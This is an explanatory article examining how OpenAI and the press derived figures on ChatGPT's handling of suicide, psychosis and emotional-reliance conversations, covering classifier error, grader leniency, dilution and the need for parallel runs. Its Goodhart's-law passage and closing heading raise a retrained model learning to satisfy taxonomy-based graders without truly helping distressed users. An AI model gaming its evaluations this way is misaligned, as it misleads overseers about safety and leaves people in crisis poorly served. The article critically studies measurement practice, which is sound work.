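# When AI developers measure their chatbots' crisis failures with their own classifiers

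## What do developers report about crisis conversations, and how are the figures made?

People bring suicidal thoughts, delusions and loneliness to chatbots, and a chatbot's developer can search its logs for these conversations and check how the chatbot replied. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published widely quoted estimates of this kind on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about a recent update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. It also reported that the rate of replies that fell short of its standard had dropped by 65% to 80%.

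These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent, and 1.2 million with a possibly unhealthy bond to the chatbot. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* recounts that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

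OpenAI did nearly all of the measuring itself. It trained the model, wrote the definitions of a crisis and of a good reply, ran the system that finds the conversations, and announced the result. Outside clinicians advised on the definitions and rated some of the replies.

### How a conversation becomes a percentage

The work has four steps: sample the traffic, detect the relevant conversations, grade the replies, divide.

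ChatGPT handles far more conversations than anyone could read, so OpenAI used a sample of its production traffic, meaning real conversations with the deployed product. According to a press article quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample's size or a margin of error.

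The next step is detection. OpenAI defines what to look for in what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation and what makes a reply good or bad. An automated system, the detection classifier, applies the definitions of sensitive conversations to the traffic and flags the conversations that fit. Deciding what counts takes judgement. OpenAI's mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance has to distinguish a person who likes chatting with ChatGPT from one whose attachment crowds out relationships, obligations or well-being.

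After running the classifier, the developer can report a prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages in some period that show a given risk. The figure depends on which unit the developer counts. Someone who sends two hundred messages in a week and mentions suicide in three of them counts fully toward that week's share of users but adds very little to the share of messages.

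The developer then grades the replies in the flagged conversations. The grader is usually another language model, which reads the conversation and judges the reply against a rubric. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical note issued on the same day as the post, confirms that language models grade the replies in the company's prepared tests. Neither document specifies who or what graded the replies in real traffic. It was probably an automated grader, since OpenAI mentions clinicians only in connection with a separate set of about 1,800 responses.

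The failure rate is the share of replies in detected conversations that do not fully meet the developer's standard. In an invented example, a developer samples 1,000,000 conversations and the classifier flags 1,500, a prevalence of 0.15%. The developer takes one reply from each flagged conversation, and the grader rejects 300 of them, so the failure rate is 300/1,500, or 20%. After updating the model, the developer repeats the exercise, and the grader rejects 105 of 1,500 replies, or 7%. The relative reduction is 1 − 7/20 = 65%. OpenAI put this kind of figure at the top of its post.

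The calculation covers the chatbot's replies but not what the person did afterwards. The final percentage can also change even if the chatbot answers exactly as before, because a broader or narrower classifier changes the 1,500 and a more lenient grader changes the 300.

OpenAI describes its method as a loop in which it defines potential harms, begins to measure them, checks its definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and adjusts the product, and then measures again. It uses its taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it responds. This is sensible, because a company that has written down what a good reply to a suicidal person looks like should train its model to give one. But it exposes the figures to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise for it. A model trained on the taxonomies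 may become better at helping people, or it may become better at producing the features they list, and a score based on the same taxonomies rises in either case.

### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI reported on three areas of risk, with two measures of prevalence and three measures of improvement for each.

| Measure | Unit and baseline | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
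|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, users | Share of users active in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.15% |
| Prevalence, messages | Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in replies that do not fully comply | Production traffic, against the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 | 65% (challenging conversations) | 65% (new model together with other safeguards) | about 80% |
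| Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' ratings | Challenging conversations, against GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |
| Automated compliance score | More than 1,000 challenging test conversations per area, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

In the self-harm column of the prevalence rows, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* mistakenly treated the two as counts of the same indicators. OpenAI also noted that some users show signs of more than one risk, so adding 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15% would count some people twice.

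A weekly share is also different from a yearly one. The yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same users came back with suicidal thoughts every week, and 7.8% if a completely new group did each week. The actual figure is somewhere between, and OpenAI has given no figure that would show where. Comparing the 0.15% with a yearly survey estimate therefore shows little. Platformer quotes one from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but the survey covers only one country and one age group, and it asked people directly.

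OpenAI's measures of improvement use different baselines and samples. When its automated scores are converted to failure rates, failures fell from 73% to 8% on the test for psychosis and mania, a relative reduction of about 89%. They fell from 23% to 9% on the self-harm test (about 61%) and from 50% to 3% on the emotional-reliance test (94%). For psychosis and mania, OpenAI's figures imply reductions of 89% on the automated test, 65% in real traffic and 39% as judged by clinicians.

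These need not contradict each other. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the other two comparisons start from the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians read a few hundred responses to difficult conversations, and the production estimate came from whatever users happened to type. All the same, the largest gain in this area is the one an automated grader measured and the smallest is the one that psychiatrists and psychologists measured. In emotional reliance the order is the same, 94% against 42%. Perhaps GPT-4o had handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did, which would leave less room for improvement over it. Perhaps the automated grader is easier to please than a psychiatrist. One cannot tell from the published numbers, and OpenAI could settle it by having clinicians and grader score the same replies from the same two models. (The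 clinicians did not always agree among themselves either; OpenAI put their agreement at 71% to 77%.)

The automated scores come from what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared conversations before its release. OpenAI deliberately made these tests hard by choosing examples highly likely to draw a bad reply. According to the addendum, it built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI introduced the tests for mental health and emotional reliance with the October update and ran the August model on them retrospectively. It says the error rates are not representative of average production traffic, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of conversations with psychotic users in August.

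Despite that warning, ABC7 News reported that OpenAI's tools are trained to direct people to crisis helplines but that the company "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% evidently comes from subtracting the 91% score on the self-harm test from 100%. ABC7 therefore treated a score on deliberately difficult test cases as a rate in ordinary use. It also treated the score as a measure of whether the chatbot names a helpline, although the test measured compliance with a whole set of desired behaviours.

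A different weakness of the production estimates is that all three are relative. OpenAI disclosed no failure rate for August or October, so readers of the post cannot tell whether a 65% reduction took the rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal intent received one graded reply, 84,000 replies a week would still fail in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

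The self-harm estimate also mixes the effect of the new model with the effects of other safeguards. OpenAI credited the 65% for psychosis and mania, and the 80% for emotional reliance, to the latest model update. For self-harm, it wrote that it had observed the 65% as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model". The recent changes listed in the post include wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break in long sessions, and the re-routing of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. These may be good measures, perhaps better than retraining, but nobody outside the company can work out how much of the 65% is due to the new GPT-5.

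The two documents of 27 October describe the automated scores differently. The post presents them as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behaviors". The addendum lists 0.926 for mental health and 0.976 for emotional reliance, up from 0.273 and 0.507, and the post's percentages are plainly the same results with the decimals cut off. But the addendum reports them under a metric called "not_unsafe", which checks only that the reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. As worded, that is a less demanding standard, because a flat reply that passes over a person's distress might contain nothing disallowed and still be far from what a clinician would want. For self-harm, the addendum has one score for conversations about intent, which rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and another for requests for instructions, which rose from 0.805 to 0.890. Neither matches the post's 77% and 91%. Presumably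 the post used a different test set, though OpenAI does not explain the difference.

### The cautions OpenAI attached

OpenAI acknowledged that the prevalence figures are uncertain, calling them its "current best estimates". Because these conversations are so rare, it explained, small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the numbers.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the true cases. The trade-off is between a classifier's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of true cases it catches, and its positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of flagged items that are true cases. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 0.07% figure is also a low rate, at seven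 in 10,000.

OpenAI did not publish its classifier's sensitivity or precision, or say whether it had corrected the prevalence figures for false alarms. The head counts in the press, such as 560,000, are therefore estimates of how many people a classifier would flag in a week. Some of those people may be writing a novel or worrying about a relative, and the classifier may miss others who are in real trouble, so the true number of people in trouble could be higher or lower.

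OpenAI also wrote that the figures might "change materially" as it refined its taxonomies, as its methods matured and as its users' behaviour changed, and that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones. If it announced next month that suicidal intent had fallen to 0.10% of weekly users, readers could not tell from the announcement alone whether fewer people were in danger or the new classifier flagged fewer of the same conversations. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to score the same conversations with the old and new versions and publish both results.

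### What OpenAI has published since

No newer prevalence estimates seem to have replaced those of October 2025. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the 0.15% figure in covering the suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. NPR multiplied that share by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the announcement of a public test for mental-health conversations, gives more than one billion weekly users. With that number, the same calculation yields 1.5 million. The increase from 1.2 to 1.5 million reflects only ChatGPT's growth, because the percentage is a year old. Platformer had hoped for updated data within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made the harms OpenAI was tracking less common.

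In the meantime, OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT's replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training that helps the model notice a risk that builds up gradually. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reported that safe-response performance improved by 50% on internal tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant on tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations.

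OpenAI again gave no base rates. It also switched from reporting a fall in bad replies in October 2025 to reporting a rise in good ones in May 2026. If "improved by 50%" means a relative gain, it could describe a rise in safe replies from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Bad replies would fall by a third in the first case and by three quarters in the second. Readers therefore can't combine these figures with the earlier 65% to calculate the total improvement.

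The closest thing to a later production figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed safety during online experimentation and had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, but it gave no rates. It also said it would look into the disparities between its offline evaluations and its online testing.

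In October 2026 Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October, wrote that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends attributes the figures to OpenAI but names neither the models nor the document that contains them. The description resembles a test in the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation that adapts to the model's answers. The score is the share of the model's messages that do not violate policy. On that test, however, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in the series. If the figures come from that test, the rise from 86% to 99% must span more than that one release.

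The 99% figure refers to single messages in conversations with a simulated user, and the share of whole conversations without a bad reply could be much lower. Suppose that a conversation contains twenty replies and that each has an independent 1% chance of breaking policy. About 18% of conversations would then contain at least one bad reply. At the earlier rate of 86% per message, about 95% would. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages. If the test is sound, the improvement is large whether one counts messages or conversations. But a parent or a regulator who hears "99% safe" is likely to assume that it refers to whole conversations.

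### The report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Judging from press accounts, the report appears not to include the share of teenagers who showed signs of a crisis. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers used it for an average of less than 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% chatted for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the teen conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, adds that more than 80% of teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning.

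These figures measure time and activity, which are only loosely related to crisis. The average could be 15 minutes even if a small group of teenagers spent their evenings confiding in the chatbot. One homework question in a three-hour session reveals little about the rest. Some conversations would have ended within five minutes of a break reminder anyway, and the figure for reminders lacks the comparison group needed to show how many, which is similar users who saw no reminder.

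On the day of the report, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, published tests in which ChatGPT's teen version rarely alerted parents to conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI could not have answered the criticism with its usage figures, since none of them measures alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) notes that OpenAI has promised to begin publishing new evaluations for users under 18. These would provide test scores, but not the number of teenagers in distress who write to ChatGPT in a given week.

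### Other developers

When OpenAI published its post in October 2025, a Windows Central writer said it was the first time, "to my knowledge", that an AI firm of this size had shared this type of data. That was one journalist's impression a year ago, and it does not establish what Anthropic, Google, Meta or the companion-chatbot company Character.AI have published before or since.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has usable information of this kind. In August 2026 the non-profit research lab Transluce announced an evaluation of how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the lab anonymised insights into how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health, which it used to make its simulations more realistic. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the lab access to study how the interface that most evaluators test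 differs from the app that most consumers use. Sharing such information with an evaluator is useful, but it doesn't give the public a prevalence or failure rate to compare with OpenAI's.

Even with such a figure, the comparison would take some care. A company might count conversations where OpenAI counts users, include implicit signs where OpenAI's user figure includes only explicit ones, and set its classifier to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Its published share could then differ severalfold from OpenAI's 0.15% even if the users were exactly the same. The products also differ, since people go to a companion app to talk to a character and often open a general assistant for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. Other things being equal, a company that searched its logs more thoroughly than its competitors would have to publish a worse-looking number.

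## How can a change to the detection classifier move the figures?

When a company replaces its detection classifier, its old and new figures are hard to compare, just as figures from two companies with different classifiers are. The new classifier can raise or lower both the prevalence and the failure rate even if users and replies stay the same.

### The share of users flagged

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to count the users the classifier flags. Some of them are true cases. The rest are false alarms, and their number depends on the classifier's specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. With p for the true prevalence, the count works out as

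flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect medical tests, and it appears among the basic definitions in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

If the true prevalence among a million weekly users is 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent, then 1,500 users are in crisis and 998,500 are not. A classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 1,200 of the 1,500. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags about 999 of the others, for a total of 2,199, or 0.22% of users. If the developer then raises specificity to 99.95%, false alarms fall to 499 and the total falls to 1,699. The reported prevalence is now 0.17%, a 23% decline, although the users are the same.

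Here the developer built a better classifier, but a worse one could produce the same 0.17%. If specificity had stayed at 99.9% and the classifier had caught only 700 of the 1,500 users in crisis, it would also have flagged 1,699 people. Readers who see only the published percentage can't tell which happened, even though the worse classifier misses another 500 people in crisis.

The figure can also go up when the classifier improves. A classifier that catches 95% of true cases, with specificity still at 99.9%, flags 2,424 users instead of 2,199. Reported prevalence rises by 10% because the classifier misses fewer people in trouble.

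False alarms add up when the figure counts users, because each conversation a person has could be wrongly flagged. If errors were independent, a classifier with 99.99% specificity per conversation would wrongly flag 0.2% of the people who had twenty ordinary conversations in a week, which is already more than 0.15%. The actual share would be lower because errors cluster. For example, someone writing a crime novel may trigger the classifier every evening but still count as one user. Even so, the reported share of users could rise simply because people chat more.

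### Working back to the true prevalence

A developer that knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

estimated prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator is the gap between how often the classifier flags a true case and how often it flags a non-case. Dividing by this gap makes up for the cases the classifier missed. In the example, the old classifier gives (0.0022 − 0.0010) ÷ 0.799 and the new one gives (0.0017 − 0.0005) ÷ 0.7995. Both come to 0.15%, so the correction removes the false 23% decline. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers.

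Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails if the classifier flags cases and non-cases equally often, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) contains a related warning, that a small denominator makes the correction unstable. A decent crisis classifier doesn't have this problem, since the denominator in the example is about 0.8. The difficulty with rare events lies in the numerator, where the developer subtracts one tiny number from another. A slight mistake about specificity is then enough to ruin the estimate:

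| Specificity the developer assumes | Estimated prevalence when the classifier flags 0.22% |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% (correct in the example) | 0.15% |
| 99.85% | 0.09% |
| 99.75% | below zero |

A mistake about sensitivity does much less damage. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of the correct 80% gives 0.17% or 0.13%.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the uncertainty is larger than the estimate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these gives a prevalence of 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, and about 80% of the variance comes from those 32 people. HIV was far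 more common among the pregnant women than suicidal planning is among ChatGPT's weekly users on OpenAI's estimate, so a developer would have to know its classifier's false-alarm rate much more precisely, which takes a great many hand-labelled conversations.

Some researchers set negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8% and set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of the items. This avoids reporting an impossible number, but a zero produced this way is not evidence that the event never happens. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge that checks AI agents handling transactions, notes that if the judge flags nothing at all, no correction can recover the true rate.

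Prevalence can also be calculated without specificity. People read a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. The prevalence is the flagged share × positive predictive value ÷ sensitivity. In the example, 1,200 of the 2,199 flagged users are true cases, or 55%, and 0.22% × 0.55 ÷ 0.8 is again 0.15%. Reading flagged conversations takes fairly little work, but sensitivity remains hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged users.

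This calculation can greatly reduce a classifier's raw count even when the classifier catches most true cases. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a classifier to find those in which people were mainly expressing themselves rather than asking for information or getting a task done. The classifier had 78% sensitivity but only 35% positive predictive value, so on the validation sample it must have flagged about 2.2 times as many conversations as truly belonged in the category (0.78 ÷ 0.35). The study treated the resulting prevalence as a noisy upper bound.

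### What a public set of conversations shows

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's classifier on the company's own traffic, but McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied a mental-health classifier to 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The classifier, a language model, scored each conversation on how central mental health was to it, how much the user was seeking help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress was. Two reviewers independently coded a validation sample of 370 conversations, and a third settled their disagreements. Against these labels, the classifier had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 67% positive predictive value.

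The prevalence depended heavily on the definition. When McBain and colleagues counted only conversations in which a real, identifiable person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, 1,317 qualified, or 0.21%. When they counted conversations with any mental-health content, 30,394 qualified, or 4.90%, which is 23 times as many. Both counts used the same conversations and the same underlying scores.

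The 95% confidence interval around the larger figure runs only from 4.84% to 4.95% because it covers sampling error alone. Classifier error affects the figure far more. With 95% specificity, the classifier would flag 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health, and the Rogan-Gladen formula, which corrects for classifier error, turns 4.90% into about −0.1%. A specificity of 95.4% would also round to 95%, but the estimate would still be only about 0.4%.

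That verdict on the study would be too harsh, because its validation sample doesn't seem to match the full collection. The three published accuracy figures are consistent only if the classifier flagged roughly 14% of the sample, nearly three times the 4.90% it flagged overall. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of 370. The sample may have contained unusually many mental-health conversations, or the yes-or-no label used in the validation may have been looser than the study's broad definition. Edwards and colleagues list such a mismatch among the reasons the formula can return impossible values.

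The 67% doesn't apply to rarer events either, because it comes from a sample in which, by the same arithmetic, about one conversation in ten was a true case. If the classifier kept its 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity but was used to detect something present in 0.15% of conversations, it would catch 1,305 true cases in a million conversations and raise 49,925 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be about 2.5%, or one true case in every 39 flagged conversations.

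If OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent is a raw flagged share, its classifier's specificity per user must be at least about 99.85%, because false alarms can't exceed the total flagged. For the 0.07% with signs of psychosis or mania, it must be at least 99.93%. Specificity this high is hard to reach. OpenAI may have reached it with a second check on flagged conversations, or it may have corrected the raw counts before publishing. But even at 99.85% specificity, false alarms alone could account for the whole 0.15%.

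### The failure rate and its denominator

The classifier also determines which replies the developer grades. Suppose it finds 1,000 severe conversations, in which the chatbot gave 200 bad replies, a failure rate of 20%. The developer then broadens the classifier, which adds 1,000 milder conversations with 20 bad replies. The rate falls to 220 in 2,000, or 11%. The developer could announce that bad replies had become 45% less common, although the chatbot's behavior had not changed and the developer had found 20 more failures.

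For dilution to produce a reduction as large as the 65% that OpenAI announced, the failure rate in this example would have to fall from 20% to 7%. That would take another 2,600 mild conversations, making the flagged share 3.6 times its old size. A reader who had the prevalence for both dates would notice, but OpenAI published prevalence for only one. Even a steady prevalence wouldn't rule the effect out. If the new classifier lost 500 of the severe conversations and picked up 500 mild ones, it would still flag 1,000, but the failure rate would fall from 20% to 11%.

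A better classifier can make the chatbot look worse by raising its measured failure rate, even as it lowers the reported prevalence. In the earlier example of a million users, the classifier flagged 1,200 true cases and 999 false alarms. If the chatbot mishandles 20% of the true cases and 2% of the false alarms, which are easier to answer well, the overall failure rate is 11.8%. Removing half the false alarms through higher specificity, which lowered the reported prevalence by 23%, raises the failure rate to 14.7%.

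Doctors have known a similar problem for decades as the Will Rogers phenomenon. The name comes from a joke, attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California in the Great Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein and colleagues described the medical version in *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985), which compared lung-cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and within each of the three main stages.

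Better imaging was part of the explanation. New scans had revealed small metastases that doctors would earlier have missed, so some patients moved from an early stage to a later one. They were sicker than the other early-stage patients but healthier than the other late-stage ones, so moving them raised the survival rate in each stage without changing any patient's outcome. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped the patients by symptoms, which the new scans couldn't alter, the two cohorts had similar survival.

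In the chatbot equivalent, a developer reports severe and mild cases separately. Suppose the severe category has 1,000 conversations with 200 failures, and the mild category has 1,000 with 50. A new classifier then moves 200 borderline conversations, 20 of them failures, from mild to severe.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 220 of 1,200 (18.3%) |
| Mild | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 800 (3.8%) |
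| Both together | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |

Both categories improve while the total stays the same. Publishing the total alongside the categories would therefore reveal this kind of reshuffling, but not dilution, where the extra conversations come from outside the count.

The problem persists in cancer statistics. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews how hospitals score the examination of lymph nodes in lung-cancer surgery. It cites a study of 16,800 patients with no cancer in the nodes examined, whose survival rose with the number of nodes examined, up to roughly 11 to 16. The study's researchers attributed the rise to fewer staging errors rather than any benefit from removing the nodes. When a pathologist examines more nodes, a patient recorded as free of spread is less likely to have cancer in a node that nobody examined.

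### Four ways the classifier can change

Many classifiers give each conversation a score, and the developer can move the threshold above which a conversation counts. Lowering it catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, used a language model to judge each session four times. For the September batch, a flag in one of the four runs was enough to select a session for possible review by psychologists. By December, the operating threshold was three of four. If the judge flags a borderline session 40% of the time and the runs are independent, the session would meet the September threshold 87% of the time and the December threshold 18% of the time.

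In August 2025, two months before it published its prevalence estimates, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that replies it should have blocked usually got through because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company added, "We're tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should." This statement is about the system that blocks replies, and it does not show that OpenAI changed the classifier that measures prevalence or that the two share any parts. A similar adjustment to the measuring classifier would make it flag more conversations and so raise the reported prevalence.

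The developer may also retrain the classifier on new examples. The new version can have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes, and this can change the figures because mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of conversation. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) drew a mental-health subset from OpenAI's public medical test, HealthBench. Its first screening missed about 6% of the conversations that a majority of experts judged to be about mental health. The misses were concentrated in recognisable kinds, and the instructions for recovering them list substance use and conversations in languages other than English. If a developer retrains its classifier to catch such conversations, the reported prevalence goes up, and the failure rate also goes up if the chatbot handles them worse than the rest.

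Changes to the taxonomy are more fundamental, because they redefine what the developer is looking for. The 23-fold gap that McBain and colleagues found shows how much such changes could move the figures. They recommend reporting crisis conversations, clinically framed ones and broader emotional ones as separate tiers. With tiers, a large number of mild conversations couldn't dilute the failure rate for crises. Borderline cases could still move from one tier to another, so the developer would also have to keep the boundaries fixed.

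The last kind of change requires no action by the developer. Users change how they write, and the same classifier becomes better or worse at detecting crises. If teenagers start to write "unalive" for "kill", a classifier trained on older messages may lose sensitivity, and the reported prevalence falls while the distress stays the same. Specificity can also vary with the messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested one crisis filter on two sets of messages. Sensitivity was about the same, 99.0% and 98.2%, but specificity was 99.2% on the first set and 85.9% on the second, which means the filter raised false alarms on 0.8% and 14.1% of the non-crisis messages.

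When a score drifts, the cause is hard to establish afterwards. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) tracked a depression-risk score on several Reddit forums from January 2024 to July 2025 and found a moderate rise in the first half of 2025. The researchers suggest that depressive language may have intensified but say they can't establish a cause. People may have felt worse or described the same feelings more openly, or the forums may have attracted different people.

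Drift also undermines the Rogan-Gladen correction, which needs up-to-date error rates. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, describes the correction as unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". A developer that measured its classifier's specificity in one year and used the number in the next would be assuming that the specificity had not changed. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) examines the reuse of a classifier on new data without new human labels. It found that the choice of which properties to assume were stable mattered far more than sampling error. As one check, it suggests making the estimate with two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which they agree.

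### Running both classifiers on the same conversations

When the developer itself has changed the classifier, the direct remedy is a parallel run, in which both versions score the same conversations. Suppose that true prevalence falls from 0.15% to 0.12% between two years, and that the developer also raises its classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%, leaving sensitivity at 80%. Per million users, the two versions would flag these numbers:

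| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First year, true prevalence 0.15% | 2,199 | 1,699 |
| Second year, true prevalence 0.12% | 1,959 | 1,459 |

Without a parallel run, the public sees only that flags fell 34%, from 2,199 to 1,459. A parallel run shows that the new classifier accounts for 500 of the 740 fewer flags and a change among users for the other 240. To do this, the developer needs a working copy of the old classifier, which it runs on the second year's traffic alongside the new one. It doesn't need to have kept the first year's conversations.

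However, the parallel run doesn't remove the classifier's errors. In the example, true prevalence fell by 20%, but the flagged share fell by only 11% on the old classifier and 14% on the new one, because both years contain nearly the same number of false alarms. To recover the 20% figure, the developer still has to correct for those false alarms, which is difficult.

The failure rate is easier to interpret when it is reported separately for conversations that both versions of the classifier flag, those that only the old one flags and those that only the new one flags. In the dilution example, the failure rate would be 20% among the 1,000 conversations that both versions found and 2% among the 1,000 that only the new one found. This would show that the overall rate fell from 20% to 11% because the new version added conversations with fewer failures, not because the chatbot improved. The grader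 has to stay the same throughout, and even then it may grade a retrained model's replies less accurately than the old model's.

Pathologists similarly re-read old tissue samples. The Gleason score grades how aggressive a prostate tumour looks under a microscope, and pathologists came to give higher scores over the years. Peter Albertsen, a urologist at the University of Connecticut Health Center, advised anyone comparing new patients with old ones to have the old slides re-read "because the yardstick has changed", according to Urology Times' *decade long gleason shift may influence study conclusions*. When his team compared old and modern readings of the same slides, the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. For the same men, mortality adjusted for the score was 28% lower with the modern readings, at 1.50 deaths per 100 person-years instead of 2.08.

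OpenAI has not published a parallel run. Its October 2025 post does not state whether one version of the classifier and taxonomy covered both the August baseline and the later traffic, which OpenAI could clarify in a sentence. If one version covered both, a new classifier can't explain any of the 65% to 80% reduction.

The missing detail makes OpenAI's own figures hard to combine. In August 2025 the company wrote that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October it announced a further 65% reduction for mental-health conversations. Together, these figures would imply that bad replies had fallen by about 74% since GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared GPT-4o directly with the October model found a 39% reduction. The difficulty of the conversations they read may explain part of the gap. The gap probably isn't due to GPT-4o performing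 better than the August GPT-5, since OpenAI's own measure put GPT-5 ahead. The company's two figures may also rest on different definitions of a bad reply or on different classifiers, in which case the combined figure is meaningless.

If both versions of the classifier miss crisis conversations in the same new slang or the same language, a parallel run will show them agreeing even though both are wrong. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations that neither version flagged to find the ones they missed.

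## How can retraining the model improve the grades more than the replies?

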